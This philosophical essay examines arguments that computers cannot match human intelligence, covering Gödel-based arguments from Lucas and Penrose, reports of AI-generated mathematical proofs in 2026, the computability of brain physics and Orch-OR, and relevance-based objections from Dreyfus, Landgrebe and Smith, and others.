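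Incompleteness applies to machines that make mistakes and revise their beliefs, as well as to machines that make no mistakes. A machine settles on a sentence if it accepts the sentence at some point and never withdraws it afterwards. Gödel's method for making a sentence refer to itself gives a sentence D that is true exactly when the machine never settles on D. If the machine settles on D, then D is false and the machine holds a false belief for ever. If it doesn't, then D is a truth on which the machine never settles. This reasoning works for any rule the machine uses to revise its beliefs.

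This doesn't help Lucas, though. To know that D is true, an observer would have to know that the machine will not settle on it, and it's hard to see how anyone could know this about a complicated machine. Turing drew a more useful lesson in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that if a machine "is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In 1950 he distinguished errors of functioning, in which the hardware fails to follow its rules, from errors of conclusion, in which the hardware works perfectly but the machine outputs a false statement. Premise 1 is plausible if it means that the hardware follows exact rules, but that leaves open whether the machine's statements form a consistent system.

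### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve. He had in mind problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

To see why, suppose that some machine's output is consistent and contains exactly what the human mind could ever prove. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true but missing from the output, so the mind could never prove it. If the mind proves only truths, it could never disprove the sentence either, so people could never settle by proof whether the sentence is true. The only way to avoid unsolvable problems of this kind is to deny that any such machine exists.

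Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he had proved it. Lucas's argument would also need the premise that people can in principle solve every problem of the relevant kind, and incompleteness gives us no reason to believe it.

Peter Koellner, a philosopher of mathematics, examined the disjunction in 2018 by writing out explicit principles about truth, knowledge and what an ideal mind could prove. When truth is defined level by level to avoid paradox, his principles imply the disjunction but neither half of it. This fits Paul Benacerraf's 1967 suggestion that a person may well be a Turing machine but, if so, cannot know which one. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that an ideal knower could even know, without contradiction, that it was some Turing machine, as long as it didn't know which one.

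Unlike real mathematicians, the "mind" in these arguments has unlimited time and memory. People will only ever prove a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it. Nobody could write that list in advance, so this is not a way to build artificial intelligence. But it means that even if Lucas were right about an ideal mind, he would not have found a theorem that some person will prove and no machine could.

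### Penrose's mathematician

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded there that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using a procedure that they can know to be sound. A sound procedure yields only truths. A computationalist can accept this conclusion, because people might use an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they can't recognise as sound.

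Putnam objected that a program able to simulate a mathematician might be far too long for anyone to read through, let alone check for soundness. Penrose had tried to block this reply by arguing that engineers would at least know how they had trained the machine. Today's neural networks fit his description well, since the training procedure is short and the result is billions of weights. But knowing how a network was trained is not enough to show that it outputs only true statements, and existing networks output some false ones.

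*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought more interesting than the first and widely ignored. In it, a mathematician supposes that he is a given formal system and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures everything I can establish by mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound.
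3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". We are supposing that this assumption is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. Sound systems are consistent, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But F′ captures everything I can establish while supposing that I am F, so I can't establish it either.
6. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

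The argument improves on Lucas's because the mathematician infers that F is sound from confidence in his own reasoning, so he doesn't have to inspect a machine and certify it as consistent.

Chalmers located the mistake in the claim to know that all of one's own firm beliefs are true. Suppose I know this about my beliefs, and take the sentence "I will never firmly believe this sentence". If I firmly believed it, it would be false, which is impossible. So I will never firmly believe it, which is what the sentence states. But now I have proved it, so I do firmly believe it, and that is a contradiction. The argument doesn't assume that I am a machine, so a being whose thinking no computer could reproduce would reach the same contradiction if it claimed to know that all its firm beliefs were true.

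Penrose answered that he needed to trust only his beliefs about whether some calculation comes out the same way for every whole number, so puzzles about belief in general would not affect his argument. This seems doubtful, because in step 3 he also has to trust what follows from "I am F", a premise about himself rather than about whole numbers. The argument also seems to need a formal theory in which sentences about truth can themselves be true. Koellner reconstructed it in such a theory and found that it still failed.

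The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems. Penrose conceded some of them but maintained that his main argument survived. Feferman also objected more generally that mathematicians work by trial and error, analogy and flashes of insight, rather than by deriving theorems from fixed axioms as a formal system does, even if their results can be formalized afterwards. He is right about this, so "I am F" describes a mathematician poorly. But a computer can also work by trial and error, so Feferman's point gives Penrose no reason to think that people do something computers can't.

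Penrose applies his reasoning to a machine in the book's best-known scene, a dialogue between a human, Albert Imperator, and an advanced robot. Moravec (1995) notes in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* that the dialogue condenses some 200 pages of argument. The robot is certain that its considered mathematical assertions are never wrong. When Albert explains the rules from which its abilities arose, it derives a contradiction. It could have avoided the contradiction by admitting that it might be mistaken. Penrose instead took the contradiction as evidence that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, an idea that he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed into a quantum theory of consciousness.

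### The AI-generated proofs of 2026

People often take a looser claim from Lucas and Penrose, that mathematics needs insight and machines have none. Lucas encouraged this reading by contrasting the living mind with "dead" formal systems, and a reviewer in Plus took Penrose to mean that mathematicians reach some conclusions by a mysterious insight that goes beyond computation. Unlike the formal argument, the claim that machines lack mathematical insight can be tested, and strong evidence against it emerged in 2026.

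In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reported that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

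*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper horribly written. But she also reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness", which suggests that the machine wasn't just repeating arguments it had read.

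Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it. The checks established that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without exploiting a loophole in the software, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

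This proof was a joint effort. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Golden's *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Unique Games proof is therefore probably better evidence of what a machine can do without a mathematician steering it.

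Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs, but as the grid gets larger, the number of additions and multiplications needed grows far faster for the permanent.

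Some philosophers don't accept that these are proofs in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have so far given very little. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the Riemann proof would fill about 60,000 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. This is a serious complaint about what mathematicians get from such proofs. But Lucas's test was whether a machine can produce a truth that a mind can, and these machines produced truths that human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

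Others now argue instead that AI lacks genuine creativity. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who holds this view because AI has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. Posing good questions is part of mathematics, but hardly any mathematicians have posed one that good either.

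None of this refutes Lucas's formal argument. He allowed in 1961 that machines might outdo people at almost everything, so he could accept all these theorems. His argument compares everything a mind could prove with everything a given machine could prove, and no finite number of successes can settle that comparison. The results checked in Lean are also theorems of Lean's formal system, which can't prove its own Gödel sentence if it is consistent.

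The formal argument fails because it assumes that people can know a system is consistent whenever the argument depends on it. The proof assistant Lean illustrates how people judge consistency in practice. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that the soundness of its underlying theory remains uncertain. He trusted the Riemann proof anyway, largely because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, and a machine could weigh that track record just as well.

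## Whether the brain's physics can be computed

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem fails, but he could still be right that the brain depends on a physical process no computer can simulate. Many people who expect computers to match the human mind rule this out with an argument like the following:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any accuracy we choose.
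3. So a Turing machine can simulate a brain accurately enough to reproduce a person's intelligent behaviour.

Premise 2 is a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis is about what a person can work out with paper and pencil, so the arguments for it don't support premise 2. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) argues that the physical thesis supports the original one, because a person who calculates is a physical system. If every physical process is computable, nobody can calculate anything that a Turing machine can't.

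The argument also sets no limit on time or memory. Even if it is sound, a simulated brain might need a computer far larger than anyone could build.

### Three physical theses

The physicist David Deutsch gave one of the first exact versions of the physical thesis in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system on which people could experiment. By "perfectly" he meant that nobody could tell the system from the simulation by preparing inputs and measuring outputs. If the outputs are random, their probabilities have to match.

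A Turing machine can't meet this standard for the physics of Newton's time. A position or a voltage varies continuously there, and most of its possible values have no finite description that anyone could write on a tape. Deutsch therefore designed a quantum computer to take the Turing machine's place. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, keep the Turing machine and ask only for a simulation to any specified accuracy. They distinguish three theses:

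- Modest: physical computing systems compute only functions that a Turing machine can compute.
- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can also answer every question about how a physical system behaves, including questions about its entire future.

The argument about the brain depends on the bold thesis but not on the super-bold one. For example, a program might predict where the planets will be on any given date even if no program could determine whether the solar system will stay together forever. Similarly, a program could reproduce everything a person does in eighty years without determining what that person would do in an infinite life.

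Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three theses is true. Deutsch explains that no single experiment could refute his version, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that none of them simulates the system in question. To reject the thesis, physicists would need a well-tested theory that contradicts it. He imagines a theory in which some device can determine, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever halt. We could test the theory by using an ordinary computer to run programs that the device had classified as never halting. If none halted, and the theory passed its other tests, we would have good reason to give up the thesis.

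Known physics contains a few possible exceptions to computability. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the equation for waves in three dimensions has solutions that start in a computable state and reach a non-computable one. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that the starting state is too intricate to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. General relativity may also allow an exception. In a design by István Németi, an observer travels into a huge rotating black hole while a computer outside runs forever. Gravity slows the observer's clock relative to the computer's, so a signal sent at any point in the computer's endless future could arrive within an hour on the observer's clock. Critics doubt that the observer would survive the signal, or that the computer could have the infinite memory it needs. Even if the design worked,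 it depends on a black hole, so it wouldn't show that brains do anything non-computable.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects the bold thesis to hold. He said in a late 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, *The future of intelligence*, that "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable", and added "so far". He guesses that Turing machines can model everything in the universe, and works on that assumption until he sees evidence against it from physics. Scott Aaronson also called the indications "pretty strong" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Scott Aaronson*.

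The lack of a counterexample is limited evidence that physics is computable. For any finite list of measurements, some program can print it, so observations alone couldn't show that a process is non-computable. Tested theories are better evidence, and Copeland and Shagrir report that known physical laws by and large lead to computable functions. But physicists still have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and Penrose expects to find non-computable physics there.

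Hassabis also argues from the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he explains that an average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, so trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, and it searches only a tiny fraction of them. Within a year, DeepMind used it to predict the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science. Hassabis takes this to show that classical (non-quantum) computers can model many more complex systems than people had thought.

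He explains why this might be so in a July 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Evolution shapes living things, weathering shapes mountains, and only stable orbits last, so natural systems have regularities that a neural network can learn. He conjectures that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. He acknowledges that chaotic systems may be difficult, and that factorising large numbers may require a quantum computer if the numbers contain no pattern to learn.

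AlphaFold is good evidence about tractability but very weak evidence about whether every process is computable. A program that tried all 10^300 shapes would eventually finish, so protein folding was never a likely example of a non-computable process. AlphaFold 2 also predicts a protein's final shape, not the motion that produces it. This matters for the possibility claim because it shows that a program can sometimes get the result of a natural process without simulating the process.

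The blogger Tom Walczak objects, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, that no recipe can predict whether a joke will be funny, although he concedes that Hassabis is making a claim about physics. That concession seems to undermine most of his objection, because if a computer can simulate a comedian's brain, then some program can judge jokes as the comedian does, even if nobody knows how to write that program.

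### Weights with infinitely many digits

Some mathematical models of neural networks are more powerful than any Turing machine. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, limited to the range 0 to 1. If all the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. With even one irrational weight, whose digits go on forever without repeating, a network can do more. Given enough time, such networks can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including questions no Turing machine can answer.

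They can do this because the weight can store the answers. Suppose we number all the Turing machines and choose a weight whose nth binary digit is 1 if machine n eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network can read the digits by doubling. If the weight begins 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875, doubling it gives 1.375. This is at least 1, so the first digit is 1. Removing the 1 and doubling again gives 0.75, so the second digit is 0, and so on. (Siegelmann and Sontag's own proof is more elaborate. It uses a fixed network of about 1,000 units, with a weight that encodes a separate logic circuit for each length of input.)

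The network gets its answers about which machines halt from the weight, which must already be set to a number that no program can calculate, with every digit correct. An error of one millionth in the weight doubles at each step, so after 20 steps it is about 1 and the digits are meaningless.

Siegelmann and Sontag say that their networks tolerate noise and imprecise parts if the errors are small enough. But the size of error they can tolerate must depend on how long the computation runs. If one fixed tolerance were safe for every computation, we could round each weight to a nearby fraction without changing any answer, and a network whose weights are fractions can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Siegelmann and Sontag also acknowledge that over any finite time, fractions would produce the same qualitative behaviour in a physical system.

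Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that noise removes the advantage. They let random disturbances shift the network's internal values at every step and required only that its answers be right with some fixed probability above one half. Under any reasonable kind of noise, however faint, the network can do no more than a finite automaton. This holds even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the network has unlimited time, and also for networks of spiking neurons. With the common bell-shaped noise, Maass and Sontag found that a network can't reliably determine whether a string of 0s and 1s began with a 0, presumably because noise eventually wipes out the memory of the first symbol.

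The theorem is compatible with great intelligence. A laptop is also a machine with a fixed number of states, because its memory is limited. But brains are noisy. For example, a synapse, the junction between two neurons, releases its chemical signal only with a certain probability. The theorem therefore rules out a brain that gets non-computable answers from the endless digits of its connection strengths.

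### Chaos

Doubling a number and dropping the whole-number part is also a textbook example of chaos, in which tiny differences in a starting state grow exponentially. Pitowsky calculated that predicting the position of a particle bouncing between mirrors to within 1/2 after k rounds requires measuring its starting position to within 2^−(k+1). For 50 rounds, that is less than one part in a thousand trillion.

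This is a limit on measurement, so chaos alone doesn't make a process non-computable. A Turing machine given the starting position to enough digits can calculate the position after 50 rounds. But nobody will ever measure a living brain that precisely, and if its activity is chaotic, a simulation of a particular person would soon diverge from what that person does.

The possibility claim doesn't require a simulation to follow one person's exact course. *Computing over the Reals* gives the example of a coin toss, which is virtually impossible to simulate because the result depends so delicately on how the coin starts. Yet any programmer can write a program that gives heads half the time. A simulated mathematician might likewise have different ideas from the original and still be equally good at mathematics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that complex systems such as brains have no adequate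 mathematical model at all, which would rule out simulating even their typical behaviour.

*Computing over the Reals* then asks whether any robust physical system is hard to simulate, where a robust system is one whose behavior doesn't change much under small disturbances. This seems the right question to ask about intelligence. A person who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 gives the same answer when tired, warm or slightly drunk, so the ability can't depend on the fifteenth decimal place of some voltage.

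### Quantum computers and randomness

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, until someone measures them. Deutsch showed that his universal quantum computer computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer by keeping a list of numbers that describe the superposition and updating the list at each step.

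The list can become too long for an ordinary computer to store. In general, 300 qubits need 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So if human thought depended on large-scale quantum computation, the bold thesis could still be true, but an ordinary computer might never be able to run the simulation in practice. We might need a quantum computer to match human intelligence. Hassabis is not convinced that even this limit is firm, because he suspects that classical computers could model many quantum systems after learning from data about them.

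True randomness threatens the bold thesis as Copeland and Shagrir state it. Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no Turing machine can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. If the universe contains sources that could produce random digits without limit, a Turing machine can't reproduce their output.

However, tossing coins does not let a machine solve problems that an ordinary machine cannot. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine answers each yes-or-no question correctly with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary machine can go through the possible sequences of tosses in order of length and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer. Once the total for one answer exceeds one half, that answer must be correct. This method may be very slow, but it always finds the correct answer.

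For the same reason, it doesn't matter for intelligence that a program can't predict which atom decays next. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* represents a radiation detector's possible histories as a branching tree. A program can generate the tree, though it can't predict which branch the real detector will follow. If a brain needs true randomness to break ties or try something new, a computer can get it from a source of physical noise.

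### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose needs a process that is neither computable nor random. He looked for it in the collapse of a quantum superposition, when a system that was in several states at once ends up in one of them. In standard quantum mechanics the outcome is a matter of chance. Penrose proposed that gravity makes large superpositions collapse by themselves, after a time of roughly

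τ ≈ ħ / E.

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed states. The more mass is in two places at once, the larger E is and the sooner the superposition collapses. Penrose calls this objective reduction, and holds that the outcome depends on a non-computable influence built into the geometry of space and time rather than on chance.

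His collaborator Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help neurons and other cells keep their shape and move material around. In the theory he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, the protein units of the microtubules act as qubits. Other proteins attached to the tubes influence, or "orchestrate", the collapse, and the outcomes affect when neurons fire. Hameroff links the process to brain waves of about 40 cycles per second, which would require superpositions to last about 25 milliseconds.

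In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark argued that superpositions in microtubules can't last nearly so long. A superposition is lost when its surroundings disturb it, a process called decoherence. Tegmark estimated that in microtubules at body temperature, decoherence happens on a scale of femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second, while neurons work on a scale of milliseconds.

Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had analysed a model of his own. He had assumed superpositions of particles 24 nanometres apart, and their theory involves much smaller separations. They calculated that the superpositions would last about ten million times longer than Tegmark had found, and suggested that ordered water and a surrounding protein gel might shield the microtubules further. But this was still far below the 25 milliseconds the theory requires, so the theory depends heavily on the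 shielding, which they did not demonstrate.

Other critics disputed the chemistry. In 2009 Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues calculated that microtubules could support only weak coherence, and another group argued that the proposed molecular switches could not work as described. Penrose and Hameroff answered that Reimers's model of a microtubule was too simple, and in 2014 they revised many secondary parts of their theory. In 2006 the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp had called such ideas "far-out" and written that even the discovery of controllable, long-lasting qubits in neurons would only make them "very unlikely".

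### What the microtubule experiments test

Recent experiments have somewhat encouraged the theory's supporters. In 2024 physicists reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan, an amino acid found in microtubules. In superradiance, many molecules that have absorbed light emit it together. Few people expected this quantum effect in warm, disorderly biological material. At Princeton, Aarat Kalra and Gregory Scholes used lasers to excite molecules in microtubules and found that the energy travelled farther than expected, but not when an anaesthetic was present.

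Critics object that the conditions in these experiments were too unlike those in a living neuron. The superradiance experiment used far more ultraviolet light than any neuron would receive, and both experiments left out ferritin, an iron-storing protein that binds to microtubules and suppresses the effect.

An experiment on living animals, also from 2024, avoids this objection. A group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took more than a minute longer to lose consciousness. The delay is some evidence that the gas acts partly through microtubules, but it doesn't show that the action is quantum. A drug that stiffens or blocks part of a cell could change an anaesthetic's effect through ordinary chemistry.

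Even if all of these results hold up, they don't bear on computability. The researchers who measured superradiance had first predicted it by calculation, using standard quantum theory. A Turing machine could simulate a brain full of such quantum effects, however slowly. Penrose's theory requires a new kind of collapse with non-computable outcomes, and no experiment has found one. In 2022 a group of Italian physicists looked for the faint radiation that a related theory of collapse predicts and didn't detect it. Penrose's original version predicts no such radiation, so this result doesn't rule it out.

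Hassabis has discussed this with Penrose and says that, to his knowledge, researchers looking for quantum mechanisms in the brain haven't "found anything convincing yet". He is betting that the brain mostly does classical computing. That looks like a good bet on the present evidence, but the physics is incomplete, so it could still be wrong.

### How a non-computable process could affect intelligence

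A non-computable process in the brain would not automatically make people more capable than machines. The brain would also have to use that process to compute things machines cannot, which is a demanding condition. *Hypercomputation* describes a possible universe that contains non-computable processes, but where nobody can use them to compute anything extra.

For a non-computable process in the brain to help a mathematician work out whether a particular program halts, its outcome would have to depend on the correct answer for that program. The link could be weak. *Hypercomputation* counts a device as usable if it predicts non-computable digits with only 51 per cent accuracy. But the signal would have to get through synaptic noise and change which neurons fire, and the mechanism would have had to evolve in animals that never needed to know whether programs halt.

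Any advantage from a non-computable process in the brain would also have to show in the finite list of answers a person can give in a lifetime. Some program could print any such list, so the process could make a visible difference only by supplying answers that no program of practical size could find in a practical amount of time. Researchers could test for this by asking people to judge whether unfamiliar programs halt, in cases too hard for every known method. If people were consistently right more often than the best software, Penrose would have evidence that his argument from Gödel's theorem couldn't provide.

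## Relevance, context and open-ended environments

Some critics of AI think that computers will fall short of people even if the brain works by ordinary physics. They argue that intelligent action depends on grasping what matters in a situation, and that no algorithm can do this because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. If they are right, no amount of computation will produce general intelligence.

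### The frame problem

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and it is still working out how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. The designers then teach a third robot to label side effects as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

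John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined the term "frame problem" in 1969, meant something narrower. Suppose a programmer writes in logic that pulling a wagon changes its position. It doesn't follow that the walls stay the same colour, so the programmer must add that pulling a wagon doesn't change colours, and must do the same for nearly every other combination of action and property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this takes almost 100,000 statements. A single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary would be much shorter. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which it can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

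Dennett's robots face the wider problem of picking out the relevant facts without first examining all the others, a problem Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Relevance also depends on the task, since the colour of the walls would matter to a robot that had to repaint the room. Fast retrieval does not solve the problem of relevance. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to realise that those two things matter.

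Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that philosophers now use "frame problem" for objections to computationalism that are only superficially related to the original problem. Dennett thinks the wider problem of finding what is relevant is real, but that everyone faces it, not just AI researchers. This seems right, because anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system has to explain how it finds what is relevant. The problem counts against the claim that intelligence is computation only if some other kind of process would explain this better.

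### Dreyfus's case against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most researchers were trying to write down knowledge as facts and rules. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, thought that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant, as he recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). People betting on a horse race, for example, usually consider the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or the jockey's recent fight with the owner, may be decisive, and an experienced gambler who learns of it will see that it matters.

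Minsky suggested giving the computer "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and include the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. It would need to know which features of the scene to look at, which would take another frame, and so on without end. He noted that researchers had avoided the problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they fixed beforehand what could be relevant.

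Dreyfus held that experience changes how things appear to skilled people, so they don't look up what is relevant. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher feels drawn to open the windows and pays no attention to the chalk dust in the corners. Dreyfus took this idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and found a possible mechanism for it in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's model, learning reshapes the patterns of activity that the brain tends to settle into, rather than adding facts to a store.

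Freeman programmed his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus accepted that this might be a step towards intelligent machines. He was therefore arguing against programs that reason from stored descriptions, not against every program. He still objected that things matter to us because of our bodies, needs and culture, so a program would need a detailed model of a human body, with its desires and pains. He saw no chance of anyone building such a model.

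The argument about frames has held up well, since the AI systems that are now best at handling everyday situations learned to do so from examples. The argument about bodies has not held up well, because language models can tell you when to open a classroom window even though they have no bodies. Dreyfus could reply that their judgments about what matters come from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, but the possibility claim does not require a machine to acquire its abilities the way we do.

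### Coping with complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system. They hold that nobody can build an "adequate" model of such a system that runs on a computer, where a model is adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. Complex systems in their sense are chaotic, draw energy from outside, and change their own parts and boundaries, among other things.

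The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from their work. He calls one of them the coping argument:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by adequately modelling some of these complex systems in our surroundings.
4. So our brains are not computers.

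Simon grants premise 1 for the sake of argument, though he points out that approximations can be very good. No general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another, yet NASA hit and diverted an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away.

He objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and elections, then premise 2 is false. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means managing imperfectly, we do cope, but then premise 3 is false, because a program can manage imperfectly without modelling the whole system.

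Simon gives the example of someone who packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, it makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. The usual rainfall for the month is enough to estimate that chance, so a computer can apply this rule without a model of the atmosphere.

Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that they never made the coping argument, and they agreed that it has a flaw. They claim instead that engineers can build a machine that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and that no such model of human intelligence is possible. Neural networks seem to be a counterexample. Their builders know the training procedure and every arithmetical step, but usually can't predict what a large network will do without running it, so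 they train it, test it and train it again.

### Emulating the brain

The emulation argument applies the same point to the brain itself:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. Our brains are such systems.
3. If our brains have no adequate model, no computer can emulate them faithfully enough.
4. If no computer can emulate them faithfully enough, our brains are not computers.
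5. So our brains are not computers.

Simon accepts premise 2 for the sake of argument and finds an ambiguity in "faithfully enough". The phrase might mean that the emulation makes every choice a particular person would make. Perhaps no computer could do that, but on this reading premise 4 would be false. Nobody can exactly reproduce the behaviour of an artificial neural network without knowing its weights either, yet the network runs on a computer.

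Alternatively, "faithfully enough" might mean only that the emulation has human-level intelligence. Premise 3 is false on this reading, because a program can simulate a realistic hurricane without predicting which houses a real one will hit. The emulation also wouldn't have to think just as people do. Simon compares it to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. Hip-hop producers made music with it anyway, and it would be odd to say the result wasn't music just because no drummer would have played it that way.

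Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that emulating the mind is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Simon does not claim to have shown that brains are computers, and he accepts that the emulation argument would succeed if someone found that human-level intelligence depends on a mechanism that no computation can replace.

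### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think that improvising with objects is an ability of this kind. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something the surroundings offer an agent, as a step offers the chance to climb. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, such as new uses for objects.
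2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm works deductively, from objects and properties that someone has already defined.
4. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Their main example is an engine block. It is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. You can't infer from its use as a paperweight that it will open coconuts. A program could deduce this if someone had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but then the use would not be new.

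Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block as its only tool. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp. But it could not tell that this discovery was progress and that pushing the block to the left was not. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck.

Premise 2 is plausible, but an algorithm doesn't need a list. A calculator can add numbers without a list of all possible sums. Premise 3 also confuses two meanings of "deductively". A weather program follows its instructions exactly, but its forecast of rain tomorrow doesn't follow logically from today's measurements. Similarly, a program could guess that a coconut will crack on an engine block, even if nothing it had stored implied this.

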